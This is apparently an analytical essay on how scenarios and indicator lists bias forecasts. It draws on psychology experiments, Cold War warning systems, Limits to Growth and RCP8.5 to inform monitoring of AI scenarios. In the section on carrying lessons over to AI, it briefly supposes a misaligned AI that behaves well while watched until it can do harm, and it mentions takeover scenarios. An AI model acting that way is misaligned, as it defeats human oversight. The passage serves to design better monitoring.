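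In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain why describing an event differently changes its judged probability. In the theory, each description of an event has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Splitting an event into named cases usually raises the total probability people give it, even though the event is the same. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen American death had various causes. One group gave "natural causes" 58%, while another judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately and gave figures that added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. The true shares were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural, so listing the cases made the estimate for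 natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes much less accurate.

The formula also suggests that a rival scenario needs comparable detail to offset a detailed disaster scenario, though real judgments won't balance as neatly as in this example. Suppose an AI disaster starts with a support of 1 and all other outcomes together have 4, which gives a judged probability of 20%. A scenario then divides the disaster into theft, sabotage and takeover, which raises the disaster's support to 2. The judged probability becomes 33% with no new evidence. If someone then describes the other outcomes in as much detail and their support doubles to 8, the judged probability returns to 20%.

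Leaving a possibility out of a list makes people judge it less likely. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". To be consistent with those estimates, people who saw a version with several main branches missing should have attributed about 47% to that category, but they attributed only about 14%. Similarly, an official who reads a set of five AI scenarios might hardly consider a sixth possibility.

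### Tetlock's exercises with political experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years, tested scenario exercises like those consultants sell to companies. He asked experts to imagine different ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. According to Econlib (2006), their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for the Canadian outcomes added up to 158%. In his book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock explained that the images were vivid and the plots plausible, so people found it harder and harder to keep the other possibilities in mind.

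Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were better forecasters overall, but the scenario exercises affected them more. LeCompte's review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was larger for specialists in the topic than for other professionals, and larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. More detailed scenarios also increased the effect. When Tetlock showed people that their probabilities added up to more than 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had developed during the exercise.

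The exercises also seem to have made forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. LeCompte calls this evidence limited, and it depends heavily on how the chosen cases turned out. Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by about one percentage point. Had it passed, some of the inflated estimates might have looked accurate, although the 158% total would still have been an error.

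These results make it harder to choose observers, since an open-minded specialist would otherwise seem the best person for the job. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% removes the most obvious error. If an expert gave Quebec's secession 40% as part of a total of 158%, that estimate would fall to about 25%. However, if vividness raised some estimates more than others, scaling them all down by the same factor leaves that distortion in place.

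### Training in scenarios and training in probability

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, later compared scenario training with probability training. The project was one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. In the first year, 2011–12, it randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to one of the two kinds of training or to none. They then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. Some worked alone, some saw other people's forecasts and some worked in teams.

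Each training module took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate more possible futures, question their assumptions and draw decision trees. Probability training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence.

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. In the version it used, scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

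Scenario training and probability training both improved forecasts, and the choice between them evidently mattered less than having either. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that probability training beat scenario training and that scenario training beat none. Among people who worked alone, average scores in a question's first week were 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training (lower is better). Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, studied the same tournament year and found no difference between the two, with improvements of 10% for probability training and 11% for scenario training. Their sample was much smaller, 384 people who had each attempted more than 30 questions, so they could easily have missed a small difference.

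Scenarios did better here than in Tetlock's earlier exercises, and the content of the training may explain why. The scenario module taught people to avoid predicting too much change and giving probabilities that totalled more than 100%, both errors the political experts had made. It also taught a method for thinking about a question, whereas a reader of *AI 2027* receives a finished story. The project combined the modules in the second year, so its later results can't show which module helped more.

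In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which of ten principles they had used. Only comparison with similar past cases was correlated with significantly better scores. It may not have caused the improvement, since questions with obvious precedents may be easier. Still, an observer can reasonably ask how often companies have lost secrets of comparable value before judging how likely a fictional theft is.

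### Judging evidence against a familiar story

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in 1979 with 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two studies with opposite findings on whether the death penalty deters murder. Both sides thought the study that supported their view was better conducted, and their views ended up further apart than they had started.

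A 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross comes closer to judging ambiguous news against a scenario. Students watched a video of a girl answering test questions, some correctly and some not. Those led to believe she came from a wealthy home rated her abilities higher than did those who thought her home was poor. Students who learned about her background but never saw the test rated her about the same in either case. Those who saw the test used its mixed evidence to support the story they had heard, even though it should have weakened that story.

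Tetlock's experts showed the same bias with their own forecasts. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs updated their beliefs by only 19% of the amount Bayes' rule required when events contradicted their forecasts, but by 80% when events supported them. Foxes updated by about 60% in both cases. Experts also explained failures away, often by saying they had been nearly right or had only got the timing wrong. The timing excuse is sometimes valid for a scenario with dates.

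*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer's table of evidence and rival explanations, is meant to counter this bias, but tests of it have been disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) had people investigate the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The method reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts newly trained in the method with untrained colleagues from the same intake. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent. In both groups, the probabilities given to a hypothesis added up to more when it was split into parts, as support theory predicts.

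Average error did fall, by 61%, when Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted each analyst's probabilities afterwards so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts. The analysts worked on a single artificial problem with a known answer, so the gain on real questions could be quite different. But an organisation that already has several people monitoring a scenario could try this with almost no extra work.

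### Benefits of scenario work

Several experiments favour scenarios. In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested management students for framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. Students who had done a scenario-planning exercise were less susceptible. In experiments published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker had business students give ranges for uncertain quantities. People usually make such ranges too narrow, and the students generally widened theirs after working with plausible scenarios.

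Wider ranges improve judgment only if people were overconfident to begin with. Both trained and untrained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were overconfident, the untrained more so. But the widening can go too far, as it did with Tetlock's experts, who came to give some credence to every possibility. A scenario may therefore be more useful to an official who has never considered fast AI progress than to a specialist who thinks about it every day.

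Scenarios can also partly correct people's memories of their forecasts. After an event, experts tend to recall having given it a higher probability than they did. LeCompte reports that when scenario exercises focused on actual past conditions, experts' recollections moved partway back towards their original forecasts. When experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%.

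### From short tasks to years of monitoring

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and they often used problems chosen to produce errors. Tversky and Kahneman said that their results did not show how common conjunction errors are in general. An observer of AI rereads the same scenario for years, discusses it with colleagues and gradually learns which of its predictions were wrong. Experiments with one-off tasks can't show whether those habits weaken the scenario's influence or entrench it.

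The Good Judgment Project ran for longer, but its questions stayed open for only 102 days on average. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, noted this in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019). He concluded that the project gives no direct evidence about the predictability of advanced AI, although its good practices looked like general skills worth copying. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored longer-range forecasts, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders, so it is unclear whether expertise in AI would help over such periods.

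Even within a few months, people were slow to revise their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. The project's best forecasters made 7.8 predictions per question on average, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. An observer should therefore set dates for reconsidering every probability, including those that recent news doesn't seem to affect.

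Support theory and Tetlock's exercises give good reason to write rival scenarios in similar detail, add a category for all other outcomes and make the probabilities total 100%. Recording those probabilities before the outcome is known is also well founded, because people misremember what they believed.

The case for using scorers who haven't read the story is less direct. It rests on experiments like Darley and Gross's and on anecdotes such as one Tetlock told in a class published by Edge (2015). John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, had observed that the analysts quickest to see that East Germany was disintegrating were new to the case. But a newcomer may miss things that a specialist would catch. One option is to give the newcomer only the indicator's definition and the evidence, and have a specialist correct factual errors before anyone compares the verdict with the scenario.

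## Indicator lists in military intelligence

Around 1948, American intelligence agencies began listing the steps an enemy would take before starting a war, a method known as indications and warning. They used and revised such lists throughout the Cold War, so the method is the longest practical test of watching for a scenario written in advance. The scenario was a Soviet attack, and analysts worked backwards from it to the troops, supplies and orders it would need.

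### The American warning system

*The Monitoring of War Indicators* (Patton, 1959) describes the indicator system for other intelligence officers. Patton defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviet Union must take before it is ready to fight. A country that fears an attack also arms its troops, so Patton wanted analysts to find the steps that a country would take only, or most likely, after deciding to go to war.

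A general list set out broad actions, and more detailed lists gave signs of them that a particular observer might see. For example, embassy staff in Moscow might notice that some underground stations had closed or that fire engines were missing from their usual places. Either might suggest civil defence preparations. Patton mentions a similar list for train passengers. According to *Study in Indications Methodology*, a later general list contained 123 types of action. One was active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or ships, and a Soviet plane flying over the American carrier Constellation counted as an indication of it. The flight was weak evidence of war, since the Soviet Union also had reasons to watch carriers in peacetime.

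A Watch Committee of senior officers from the main agencies judged the evidence every week, supported by a permanent staff of 25. The staff sifted reports until Monday and drew up an agenda, and each agency reviewed its own material on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning the committee drafted its conclusions in a two- to three-hour meeting. Analysts then checked the supporting text, and the printed report went out on Friday. In a crisis the committee could get a conclusion to the White House in under an hour. Patton credited this speed to its weekly practice in settling disagreements.

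When several indications seemed to fit together, the analysts asked collectors to look for the indicators that should come next. They could also warn in stages of increasing strength, first expressing only unease, then naming the further steps that would make war likely, and finally stating that an attack was coming. Some people suggested feeding weighted indicators into a machine that would give a "temperature" reading. Patton was hesitant because much of the information was uncertain and the weights would be even less certain.

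### What long use taught the analysts

Cynthia Grabo specialised in warning from 1949 to 1980 and wrote for the Watch Committee throughout its existence. In *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002), a shortened version of her classified textbook from the 1970s, she is less hopeful about the lists than Patton was. Ticking off items, she wrote, "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and collectors see only a fraction of those, so an observer who waits for most of the list to come true will not see the war coming.

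Patton's lists sorted indicators into four stages, from long-range preparation to imminent attack. Grabo reports that most later lists dropped these stages because they could mislead. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for more than three months. In 1956, the Soviet Union took only a few days to make all its preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt. The same steps could come months or days before an attack, so they were poor evidence of when it would happen.

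Grabo preferred a chronology, which lists every unusual event by the day it happened instead of the day the report arrived. Reports of related actions may reach an analyst weeks apart, and sorting them by when the events happened can show that several preparations began at the same time. She also thought indicator lists might be most useful to the people who wrote them, who had to learn in detail how an enemy would go to war and seldom needed to look at the list afterward.

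A week with few warning signs was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Grabo estimated that things are fairly normal about 95% of the time, so an agency that always reported "normal" would usually be right even if it knew nothing. In 1962 the Soviet Union prepared thousands of troops and whole missile regiments for Cuba, but no rumour of it reached the West from inside the Soviet Union. American analysts had to rely almost entirely on what they saw at sea and in Cuba. Even in Berlin, where Western intelligence collection was better than anywhere else in the communist world, the available evidence had pointed to a different and milder measure before the communists closed the border inside the city in August 1961.

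### Israel before October 1973

Israeli military intelligence had a precise theory of when Egypt would attack, which analysts called "the concept". They believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The theory was based on good secret sources and had once described Egyptian thinking accurately. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his generals to prepare for war with the weapons they had. He wanted only to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and he did not need long-range bombers for that.

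Patton's article had warned against this error with its working assumption that an enemy may decide to fight without the forces that outside analysts think it needs. The Israelis had in effect decided to take the other indicators seriously only if long-range weapons arrived. An observer who thinks an event is almost impossible needs overwhelming evidence to change that judgment, so each new sign can seem too weak.

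An earlier false alarm had strengthened the theory. In the spring of 1973 Egypt appeared to be preparing for war, and the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness at considerable expense. Military intelligence thought war was unlikely, and none came. When Egyptian troops massed again that autumn, the same analysts had more authority, and the army remembered what the false alarm had cost.

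Egypt concealed its preparations inside an annual exercise. It moved troops and bridging equipment to the canal, called up reservists and then made a show of releasing some of them. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote in early October that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass the reports on. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union hurriedly flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Israeli military intelligence described the threatening deployment on the 5th but still judged an Egyptian attack improbable. That night a well-placed Egyptian source warned that war would begin at sunset the next day. The war began at two in the afternoon, before Israel had mobilised its reserves.

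The signs differed greatly in value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gave war a 2% chance that autumn. Egypt would certainly hold a large exercise if it planned to attack, but it would also hold one in 90% of autumns without a war, so the exercise has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If the evacuation had a 50% chance of happening before a war and a 1% chance otherwise, its ratio would be 50. The two signs together would raise the probability of war to about 53%. The evacuation was informative because it was rare and Egypt's cover story did not explain it.

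### RYAN, the Soviet search for signs of a nuclear strike

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). The resulting programme was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Senior Soviet commanders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, and the United States was about to station missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet soil in less than ten minutes.

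In February 1983 Moscow sent its stations abroad a list of 20 tasks, including checks on blood banks and the activities of church leaders. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) was much longer. It told officers to look for crowded parking at the White House, officials all leaving a reception early, and the mass slaughter of livestock. Another sign was the closure of the largest museums, "maybe under the pretext of repair work". That clause makes the indicator nearly useless, because a museum closed for genuine repairs also matches it.

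*Watchman for All Seasons*, an American article on warning, also includes a strange item when it imagines an analyst asking whether a hostile country has begun crating its art treasures. A more serious flaw in RYAN was that officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. The reports Moscow had demanded then alarmed it, and it asked for more.

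*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses East German files to describe how the programme grew. By 1986 the catalogue had 292 indicators, and East German intelligence reported that it could cover 226 of them to some degree. The files give no sign that anyone ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would mean an attack. If each of the 226 had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, about 11 would appear in a typical one. Many indicators were also based on the assumption that NATO would prepare as the Soviet side would, by stockpiling fuel and meat for a long war.

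### How close RYAN came to causing harm

The dispute is mainly about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Staff put on protective suits, moved to a wartime headquarters and used a new message format for nuclear orders. These events resembled several items that appeared in the KGB's catalogue the next year. Gordievsky later recalled telegrams from Moscow, sent on 8 or 9 November, implying that the countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun.

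Some evidence suggests that the exercise was dangerous. Days after it ended, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces at the time, told an interviewer that his and other nuclear units went on combat alert. In 1990 the American president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board rejected an American estimate from May 1984, which had found that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict.

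In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles argues from Eastern European archives that RYAN could not have set off a crisis because it was still a research project. A month before the Able Archer exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. Miles adds that NATO held similar exercises every year, that Soviet officials' memoirs do not mention Able Archer, and that the claim linking it to RYAN rests on Gordievsky's word. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) also concludes from East German files that RYAN probably did not have the central role others have given it. *Crying Wolf?*, the Wilson Center's short review of the dispute, notes that the Soviet government knew Able Archer was a routine exercise.

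The sceptics have the stronger case on RYAN itself. Even the National Security Archive, which thinks the risk of war by miscalculation was real, says there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. Soviet leaders could have feared the new missiles without RYAN. However, most KGB files are still closed, and RYAN may have been harmless in 1983 only because few people relied on it yet. East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, thought it a waste of time. In 1984 he and a KGB deputy director discussed the danger of being deceived by its indicators, but the programme kept expanding.

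Later reports were calmer. The KGB's monthly summary *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1988) recorded extraordinary meetings of America's National Security Council, one of the main indicators in the catalogue, but added that the meetings were about Panama. This ordinary explanation allowed a reader in Moscow to dismiss the match. The programme continued until late 1991, long after the fear that had started it had faded.

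### Warnings that proved right

According to Grabo, analysts who used the indications method correctly forecast both North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 and China's entry into that war, but few people believed them. She was defending her own profession, though, and may have remembered its successes better than its failures. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warnings should be placed on a spectrum between full success and complete failure. The Korean forecasts would fall somewhere in the middle.

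The warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a better-documented success. Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops near the border in spring 2021 and then withdrawn some of them, which could have dulled attention as the Israeli alarm of 1973 did.

When the troops returned that autumn, American agencies treated the build-up as a possible invasion from the start. In late January 2022 American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. Blood had also been on the KGB's list, but these supplies were stronger evidence of war than a donation drive in an American city. Donation drives have many ordinary causes, and an army on exercise has little need for stocks of blood that soon spoil. In mid-February Russia announced that some units were going home, and American officials replied that thousands more had arrived. The invasion began on 24 February.

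French intelligence could see the same troops. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later told Le Monde that his services had thought the cost of conquering Ukraine would be too high for Russia to try. Like the Israelis in 1973, they relied on a theory of what a sensible enemy would do. The Americans also had secret intelligence about Russian plans, so the case does not show that indicators alone would have been enough. Many American officials also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

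### What carries over to AI

Routine activity that looks like preparation is at least as common in AI as in military affairs. A developer may buy more chips, tighten its security or delay a model because it has built something dangerous, or for ordinary commercial reasons. Observers need a record of what is normal for each company. They should give more weight to events that ordinary reasons don't explain, such as the evacuation of the Soviet families in the military case.

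False alarms will also make people pay less attention to AI warnings, especially if a scenario's dates pass without the events it described. Patton's staged warnings offer some protection. If nothing happens, an observer who reported unease and named the developments that would turn it into alarm loses less credibility than one who predicted a disaster.

The incentives that Gordievsky described can also arise without a foreign enemy. An organisation that pays people to find signs of a dangerous scenario will probably receive many, even if the scenario is not happening. It can reduce this problem by asking staff to give the most likely innocent explanation for each match and to report how many indicators they checked without finding one.

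The problem of deception applies only partly to AI. Egypt had a plan, a date and a reason to hide both, but the harm in many AI scenarios could happen without anyone intending it. A company that automates its research may be secretive, but there is no decision to attack for a spy to discover. A misaligned AI system that knew people were watching it would be more like Egypt, since it could behave well until it had an opportunity to do harm. Indicators for such a system should be hard for it to fake.

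Military indicator lists also drew on the enemy's doctrine and its conduct in earlier crises. There is no earlier AI takeover to study, so applying the method to loss of control over AI, as researchers did in 2026, relies more on reasoning about which steps a takeover would require.

The steps before an attack may be hard to see. Armies have to move fuel and ammunition first, but missiles that stand ready need far less visible preparation. Patton admitted that his colleagues had no satisfactory indicator list for missiles, and the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–61* (1961) predicted that dependable military indicators would become scarcer as missiles grew in importance. Training a large AI model resembles moving an army because it takes chips, electricity and months of work, but once a model is running, observers may get little warning before it does something harmful, as with a missile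 that stands ready.

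## Economic and climate scenarios compared with decades of data

Intelligence analysts could test their indicator lists only in occasional crises. World economic and climate scenarios usually give a value for every year, so researchers can compare them with decades of measurements. They have repeatedly made this comparison for the computer runs in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller about the end of economic growth, and for RCP8.5, a pathway of high greenhouse gas emissions. In both cases, researchers using similar data disagreed about which scenario the world was following.

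### The runs in The Limits to Growth

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the book for a group called the Club of Rome. Their model, World3, links population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. The team fitted it to data up to 1970, then varied the assumptions to produce 12 runs. They said the runs were not exact predictions.

In the standard run, people carry on as they did before 1970. According to *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008), extracting resources takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half of the resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when only a quarter of the resources remain. Industry can no longer replace its worn-out machines, so output falls, followed by food, health care and finally population.

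A second run doubles the resources, and pollution causes the collapse instead. The "comprehensive technology" run adds recycling, cleaner production and higher crop yields. In the 1972 book, this run only delays the collapse, but in the 2004 edition it ends in a milder decline. In the "stabilised world" run, people also choose smaller families and limit industrial output, and avoid the decline.

### Which run the data fitted

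Turner compared three of the runs (all but the one with doubled resources) with data for 1970–2000 on the model's eight main variables. Some of these had no direct measurement. For pollution, for example, Turner used the amount of carbon dioxide in the air above its level in 1900. The first test looked at the year 2000 and allowed a gap of up to 20% in a variable's value and 50% in its rate of change. The second measured the typical gap over the whole period:

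deviation = √(average of (model − data)²) ÷ average of the data

If the data average 100 and the model is always 10 too high or too low, the deviation is 10%.

The standard run fitted best, with deviations below 20% for everything except the death rate. The other two runs had too much food and too little pollution. By 2000 the comprehensive technology run had services per person 35% above the level suggested by electricity use and 80% above the level suggested by literacy. These failures counted against the idea that the world was already following either of those runs.

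The evidence for a coming collapse was much weaker. All three runs were still growing in 2000, so the data could test only the growth phase. Between 76% and 91% of non-renewable resources remained, depending on the estimate of the original stock, and all three runs fell within that range. The resource data therefore could not distinguish the standard run, in which resource depletion causes the collapse, from the other two. The standard run's population figure was accurate partly because errors in its birth and death rates cancelled out.

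Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended most of the data to 2010 and again favoured the standard run. In that run, industrial output per person starts to fall sharply in about 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020, and population shrinks by about half a billion per decade from 2030. Turner also checked the model's cause of collapse against data on oil. Producers were getting about 10 to 20 units of energy for each unit they used, which implies that extraction took 5–10% of capital, as in the model. Checking the cause is a better test than comparing totals, but the model also gives a share that low long before a collapse.

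The projected fall in industrial output did not happen in 2015. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared newer data with the 2004 version of the model, including the run with doubled resources. Over the last five years of data, industrial output per person in the standard run hardly grew on one measure and fell slightly on the other, while actual output kept rising.

Herrington added two variables, human welfare and ecological footprint (a measure of people's demands on nature), for a total of ten. For each variable, she gave a point to the run that came closest to the data, provided it passed both of Turner's tests. If runs tied, each got a point. Comprehensive technology scored 7, doubled resources 6, the standard run 4 and the stabilised world 3. The table shows how far each run was above or below the latest data, in percent, for five of the variables.

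| Variable | Standard run | Doubled resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6 | −5 | −5 | −11 |
| Birth rate | −17 | −10 | −10 | −22 |
| Food per person | −15 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
| Human welfare | −4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Ecological footprint | 15 | 19 | 18 | 13 |

One of the two leading runs ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline, but Herrington explains that they hardly diverge before 2020 and that another year's data could change the count. The score of 7 to 6 is therefore almost no evidence about which of the two futures to expect. On food and ecological footprint, the stabilised world comes closest to the data, even though it assumes that humanity changed its priorities in 2002.

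Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, later found that the standard run again fit the data better than the run with doubled resources, with a total error of 0.33 compared with 0.35. They used the same version of the model and similar data but weighted the variables and compared several of them by yearly growth. They then had a computer adjust 35 of the model's parameters, which cut the error to 0.27. The adjusted run showed a collapse between 2024 and 2030, caused by a shortage of resources.

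A better fit to the past is to be expected with so many adjustable parameters. The computer raised the average life of industrial capital from 2 years to 15 and set the labour force at 102% of the working-age population, which is hardly possible. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peaks is unreliable and that the model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising. Even so, *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* (Bardi, 2025), which defends the model, used their results to describe a cliff "right in front of us".

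### The critics of the model

All the turning points in the book's graphs come after 2000, so the common criticism that it predicted the exhaustion of resources or a collapse before then is false.

A stronger objection came from economists such as Robert Solow, who argued in 1973 that the model had no prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and invent substitutes. Defenders reply that the model includes industry's past responses to scarcity, and that some runs assume much faster technical progress than history would suggest. The critics were more accurate about resources, at least. Herrington notes that by about 1990 fossil fuels had turned out to be more plentiful than the standard run assumed. In 2000 Jorgen Randers, one of the book's authors, proposed pollution as the more likely limit, so he already doubted the standard run's cause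 of collapse by the time Turner found that this run fitted best.

Critics also say the result depends on fine-tuning. According to Foresight Institute's *acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism*, changing just three parameters by 10% removes the collapse. Turner repeated that test and found that the changes only delayed the collapse, because they kept material consumption steady for decades. That is a good answer to the claim that the collapse disappears, but an observer who wants a date for a warning still has a problem if small changes can move the collapse by decades.

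### Why late divergence makes monitoring hard

If two scenarios give nearly the same values until 2020, data from before 2020 can hardly show which one is more accurate, however long the series is. Fifty years of agreement with the data can show that a model describes growth well, but not that it correctly predicts how growth ends.

The less accurate the measurements are, the longer observers have to wait after the scenarios start to separate before they can tell them apart. Suppose a quantity grows by 2% a year in one scenario and 3% in another. The gap takes about ten years to become as large as the error if measurements can be wrong by 10%, and two years if they are accurate to 2%.

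Observers can also look for a variable on which the scenarios diverge earlier, usually one closer to the cause. In the standard run, the share of capital going into extraction has to rise before industrial output falls. Someone who measured that share every year would have a better chance of foreseeing the decline than someone who measured population, which is far easier to count but among the last variables to change.

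### The dispute over RCP8.5

Climate modellers need assumptions about future emissions, and in the late 2000s they chose four pathways, each named for its approximate extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5 was the highest, and RCP4.5 was one of the two in the middle. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) explains that RCP8.5 represented the top tenth of the scenarios available in 2007. That did not give it a 10% probability, because nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely. Many studies nevertheless called it "business as usual", which made an extreme case sound like the default.

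In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that it was misleading to call RCP8.5 "business as usual". The scenario would require coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, but coal use had levelled off and renewable energy was getting cheaper. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, well below the nearly 5°C usually associated with RCP8.5. They also wanted researchers to say how likely each pathway was. Other researchers objected that a single set of probabilities could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty.

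That August, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5, finding that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway's. According to their own institute's account, Woodwell Climate's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, they also considered it the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. ICCI's *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming* (2020) summarises this part of the argument differently, saying that human emissions would probably fall between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 from 2030 to 2050, but that carbon from sources the models left out, such as thawing permafrost, would bring the total closer to RCP8.5.

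The emissions record supported both sides because they used it to answer different questions. Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide released so far, so a running total is a sensible measure of the damage already done, but it is poor at showing a change in direction. Suppose emissions grow by 2% a year for ten years, then level off in one scenario and keep growing in another. After five more years, annual emissions differ by 10%, but the totals since the start differ by only 2%. Schwalm and his co-authors calculated that keeping pandemic restrictions until the end of 2020 would lower the total since 2005 by less than 1%, even though emissions that year fell sharply.

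The 1% match also hid two errors that partly cancelled out, as in World3's population figures. Hausfather and Peters pointed out that fossil fuel emissions were already below RCP8.5, while estimated emissions from deforestation and other land use were above it. Fossil fuels drive most of the pathway's later growth, so their emissions are a better indicator of whether the world is still following it.

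Fossil emissions are still rising, but the gap between them and the RCP8.5 pathway has since grown much wider. The Global Carbon Project, which compiles the yearly figures, estimated emissions at a record of about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2025. RCP8.5 has about 46 billion tonnes for that year, and RCP4.5 has about 38 billion. RCP8.5 then rises to more than 70 billion tonnes by 2050, and actual emissions would have to almost double in 25 years to reach that level.

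In 2026 the researchers preparing scenarios for the next major United Nations climate assessment dropped RCP8.5 and its successor. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, report that these researchers now consider such high emissions implausible, partly because of the falling cost of renewables. President Trump posted in response that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The new set has seven scenarios, and according to Gloninger, in *They're Cheering the Wrong Scoreboard*, it also leaves out the old pathway at 7.0 watts per square metre, which assumed a population of almost 13 billion.

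Climate researchers still disagree about why RCP8.5 became implausible. The scenario group gives climate policy as one reason, but *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?* (2026) rejects the claim that policy was the main reason and says RCP8.5 should have been retired sooner. If policy made the difference, RCP8.5 may have been a useful warning that people acted on. If the world was never likely to burn that much coal, it was a bad baseline from the beginning. The emissions record alone can't settle this, because it doesn't show what emissions would have been without those policies.

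The harm a bad baseline does depends on the decision it is used for. Projected warming by 2050 differs only modestly between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, so Schwalm and his co-authors had a reasonable case for using the higher scenario to test plans over that period. By 2100, the two projections differ by more than 1°C.

### Signposts and triggers in the Thames Estuary plan

In adaptive planning, planners who can't tell which scenario is coming true decide in advance what they would do in each case and what observation would make them do it. They choose a first set of measures, identify the conditions under which those measures would no longer be enough, and work out which measures could follow. They then monitor indicators, called signposts, and decide on the next step when a signpost reaches a set threshold, called a trigger.

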